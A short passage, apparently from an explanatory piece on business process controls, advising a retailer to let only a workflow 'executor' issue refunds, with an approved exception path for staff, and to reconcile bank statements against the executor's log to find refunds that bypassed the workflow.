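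The retailer can prevent much of this by letting only the executor make refunds, as long as staff have an approved way to handle exceptions. It can also compare its bank statements with the executor's log. Any refund that appears only on the bank statement bypassed the workflow, and if many of these refunds have the same cause, the workflow probably needs another branch.
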